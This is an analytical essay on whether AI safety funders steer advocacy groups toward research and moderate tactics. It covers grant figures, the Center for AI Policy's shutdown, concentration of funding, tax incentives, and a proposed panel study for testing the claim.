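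In a plan for how it would spend a €200,000 grant, PauseAI proposed hiring a social media director, a video maker and a web designer. It expected them to bring more people to its protests. If they did, the grant would both make the group more professional and increase participation, much as paid organizers did for the community group in Knoxville.

### The argument that funders favor research

Tristan Williams worked for the Center for AI Policy, which tried to persuade Congress to pass strong safety laws. In *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, he estimates that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy. He also cites Green-Lowe's estimate that American AI governance groups employ three researchers for every advocate, but thinks five to one is more realistic. Another post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, puts the ratio in American AI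 safety at about 3.6 to one.

The 3 percent figure is a rough estimate. Williams found that less than 2 percent of publicly listed grants went to direct advocacy, but funders may be especially unlikely to list such grants. In an appendix, he is 90 percent confident that the true share is between 1 and 15 percent. His best guess implies about $20 million a year. The AI company Anthropic has since given that much to one lobbying group, Public First Action, so the estimate is probably out of date.

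*if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, an appeal to individual donors, compares the size of grants. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave nearly $40 million to MATS and $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a technical group. The author found only one notable grant from Coefficient Giving to a 501(c)(4), $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024. The author also counted only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025. A reader replied with at least five more, each above $1 million, and the author conceded that searching for the word "policy" was unreliable. The difference in grant sizes is therefore better evidence than the count.

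The same appeal contrasts the $105 million that 11 large technology companies spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. The gap on AI safety is smaller than these figures suggest, because the companies also lobby on taxes, privacy and many other subjects. But even if AI safety accounted for only 1% of their lobbying spending, they would have spent more on it than the Center's lobbying arm did.

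The Center for AI Policy is the clearest case of an advocacy group that closed for lack of money. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and three offices accepted changes it proposed to draft bills. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that traditional donors had declined to keep funding it and that it would close unless it found new money within 30 days.

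When Williams began his account, he believed that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy. He changed his mind after people familiar with the funders told him that the Center's own mistakes mattered more. It had hired too quickly, some employees did not suit their jobs, and two founding team members left early. Other advocacy groups had found money. Williams still thinks funders set the standard for advocates too high. His account is more convincing because he reports evidence against his original view.

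Green-Lowe makes a different complaint, that funders never told him how many meetings, bills or news stories they expected for their money, and that they judge most policy grants informally. Without written criteria, a grantee has to guess what the funder wants. An adviser to wealthy donors recalls strategy meetings at which people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. The adviser works across several causes and would gain from having more funders, but the account describes a kind of self-censorship that does not appear in a funder's records.

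Self-censorship can affect the views an organization states as well as the tactics it uses. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* says that many organizations censor themselves, and notes that less than 1 percent of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI explicitly mentioned existential risks. A reader who searched the submissions for related ideas found that about 7 percent raised loss of control or similar dangers. Many of the organizations that did not mention extinction probably do not expect it, so their silence alone does not show that they feared a funder.

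### One funder or several

Some people in the field worry more about one organization having so much influence than about research. If a program officer at Coefficient Giving misjudges a group, few other funders are large enough to support it instead. In early 2025 Todd listed several kinds of work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, many non-US think tanks, and groups associated with the rationalist community, such as MIRI. These choices concerned politics, geography and reputation more than disruptive tactics, but they still affected which views in the field had funding.

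Critics of concentrated funding also point to the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had financed a large AI safety fund. People had left their jobs to start projects with the fund's money, which disappeared within months. These critics argue that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be safer than one twice as big.

The main objection to having more funders is that it makes it easier for a harmful project to find support. If nine out of ten funders refuse a risky campaign, the one that misjudges the danger can still pay for it. A few large funders that share their assessments would reduce this problem, though sharing them might also lead the funders to make the same mistakes. Coefficient Giving itself has called for more independent funders. It estimates that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as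 what Good Ventures would fund next.

The next large donors may come from the AI companies. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The pledges would have come to about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, but they are not legally binding. Some activists expect more of this money to go to technical research than to campaigns against the companies that produced it. PauseAI plans to ask anyone giving more than £10,000 whether they have major financial interests in AI, because such a donor might want the group to protest against one company and spare another.

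### Reasons other than funders' pressure

Many people in AI safety sincerely believe in working quietly with officials and companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes this "inside game" as the field's usual approach and reports a debate over whether to seek broad public support as climate activists did. The case for caution is that a badly run campaign could make AI safety a partisan issue or lead to a flawed law that Congress never repeals, whereas failed research usually just wastes money. Even a donor with no dislike of politics could therefore demand more of advocates than of researchers.

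Shared training is another explanation. Williams estimates that the major funders employ four times as many academic researchers as experts in advocacy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who studied the field's online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found a close-knit community that relied heavily on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that its members would think too much alike.

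People with the same background may prefer research even if nobody pressures them. But Coefficient Giving funded much of the training, including MATS and BlueDot Impact, so shared training is partly a result of field-building. Grants may therefore have influenced the career choices of AI safety researchers who never worried about funding themselves.

Tax law also makes research cheaper for donors. Using the rules that took effect in 2026, *if you want us to win* gives the example of a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3):

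1. The first 0.5 percent of her income, or $25,000, earns no deduction.
2. She deducts the other $975,000 at 35 percent, which saves her $341,250 in federal tax.
3. The gift therefore costs her $658,750.

A 501(c)(4) would receive only $658,750 for the same personal cost, so the research charity gets about 52 percent more.

The law explains less about the funding of groups that campaign as 501(c)(3) charities, because foundations can legally give them grants. In a reply to the article, another donor named two such charities that were short of money, PauseAI US and Palisade Research, which also informs policymakers. Donors' preferences must therefore matter too.

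### Donors who want stronger limits

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, committees that can veto projects, and off-switches. The Fund supported the Center for AI Policy more than once and gave early money to PauseAI US. Coefficient Giving has also funded some advocacy. The post *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) ranked Palisade among the best advocacy groups, and a Coefficient Giving grant investigator pointed out in a comment that the organization had recently recommended a grant to Palisade.

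These cases are evidence against the claim that funders support only modest goals, but weaker evidence against the channeling thesis, which is about tactics. A law requiring an off-switch in every large data center would be a drastic change, but Tallinn's grantees mostly pursue such changes by lobbying and persuasion.

Tallinn is also an awkward example of a patron, because if advanced AI could kill everyone, he would benefit from preventing that as much as any protester would. This makes it hard to tell the movement's beneficiaries from sympathetic outsiders, a distinction that was fairly clear when white donors funded Black civil rights groups. But unlike most people who share the danger, Tallinn can still decide which groups can pay salaries.

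Moderates have also become harder to identify. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace development. That month an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans, according to NDTV.

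In 2023, a group that asked for slower AI development was asking for far more than the industry's leaders supported. By late 2026, the same request sounded much like what two of those leaders were saying. If a researcher rated groups by how far their demands were from current opinion, the group would seem to have become more moderate even though its demand hadn't changed. Slower development is also a weaker demand than PauseAI's treaty or Stop AI's permanent ban, so a researcher should record what each group asked for instead of whether it favored "slowing AI".

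### A test

A panel study could help show whether AI safety funders selected moderate groups, changed them or created them. It would cover every organization that worked on the risks of advanced AI at any time from 2015 to 2026, including informal groups and groups that have since shut down. Grant databases would miss Stop AI, so the researcher would also need news reports, court records and lists of events.

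For each year, the researcher would record each group's legal form, number of paid staff and income from each funder. Two people who did not know who funded the group would then code its public actions as research, advice to officials, lobbying, lawful protest or disruption. They would separately code its strongest demand, from voluntary standards to a ban. Without the second code, the study would miss the change in a group that kept lobbying but stopped asking for a pause.

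The collapse of FTX is a useful funding shock because its AI safety grantees did not cause it. But ChatGPT came out the same month and affected the whole field. Suppose the share of former FTX grantees calling for binding limits on AI rose from 10 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, while the share among similar groups without FTX money rose from 10 to 35 percent. ChatGPT and other events would explain about 25 points of the grantees' increase, and losing the grants might explain the other 5.

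Good Ventures' withdrawal from whole categories of work is a second possible shock, although the foundation chose those categories partly for political reasons. The recent surge in grants is a third. The number of proposals Coefficient Giving's staff could evaluate had limited its spending, so some groups probably got money earlier than others only because a program officer had time for them.

| Route | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
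|---|---|---|
| Selection | Groups that avoided protest before applying were more likely to get grants, and did not change afterward | Protest groups with similar size and experience were as likely to get grants |
| Transformation | Grantees dropped protests or strong demands more often than similar groups did, and some resumed them after losing the money | Grantees and similar groups changed by the same amount |
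| Founding | New research groups that funders started or first paid for account for most of the field's growth | Most of the growth came from groups that had operated for years without a major funder |
| Belief in inside work | Groups and volunteers with no grants, and no plans to seek them, made the same choices | They protested or lobbied much more than grantees with similar views |
| Charity law | Groups with the same funder and aims used different tactics depending on their tax status | Tax status made little difference |

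Researchers and activists have done parts of this work. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants, Epoch AI lists its larger donations by date, and several people have counted researchers and advocates. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* codes disputes over AI, including the pause letter and a hunger strike against Anthropic, and how companies responded. Because it covers only disputes, it would omit an organization that spent five years publishing papers without causing one. No published study seems to have linked yearly grants to yearly tactics across the whole field, or compared successful grant applicants with rejected ones.

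Such a study would have trouble measuring the effect of grants on protest, because so few AI safety groups have ever protested that a change in tactics by PauseAI US or Stop AI could alter the result for the whole field. The effect on demands would be easier to measure, because many more groups could have changed their demands after a grant, and their old policy proposals are usually still online.
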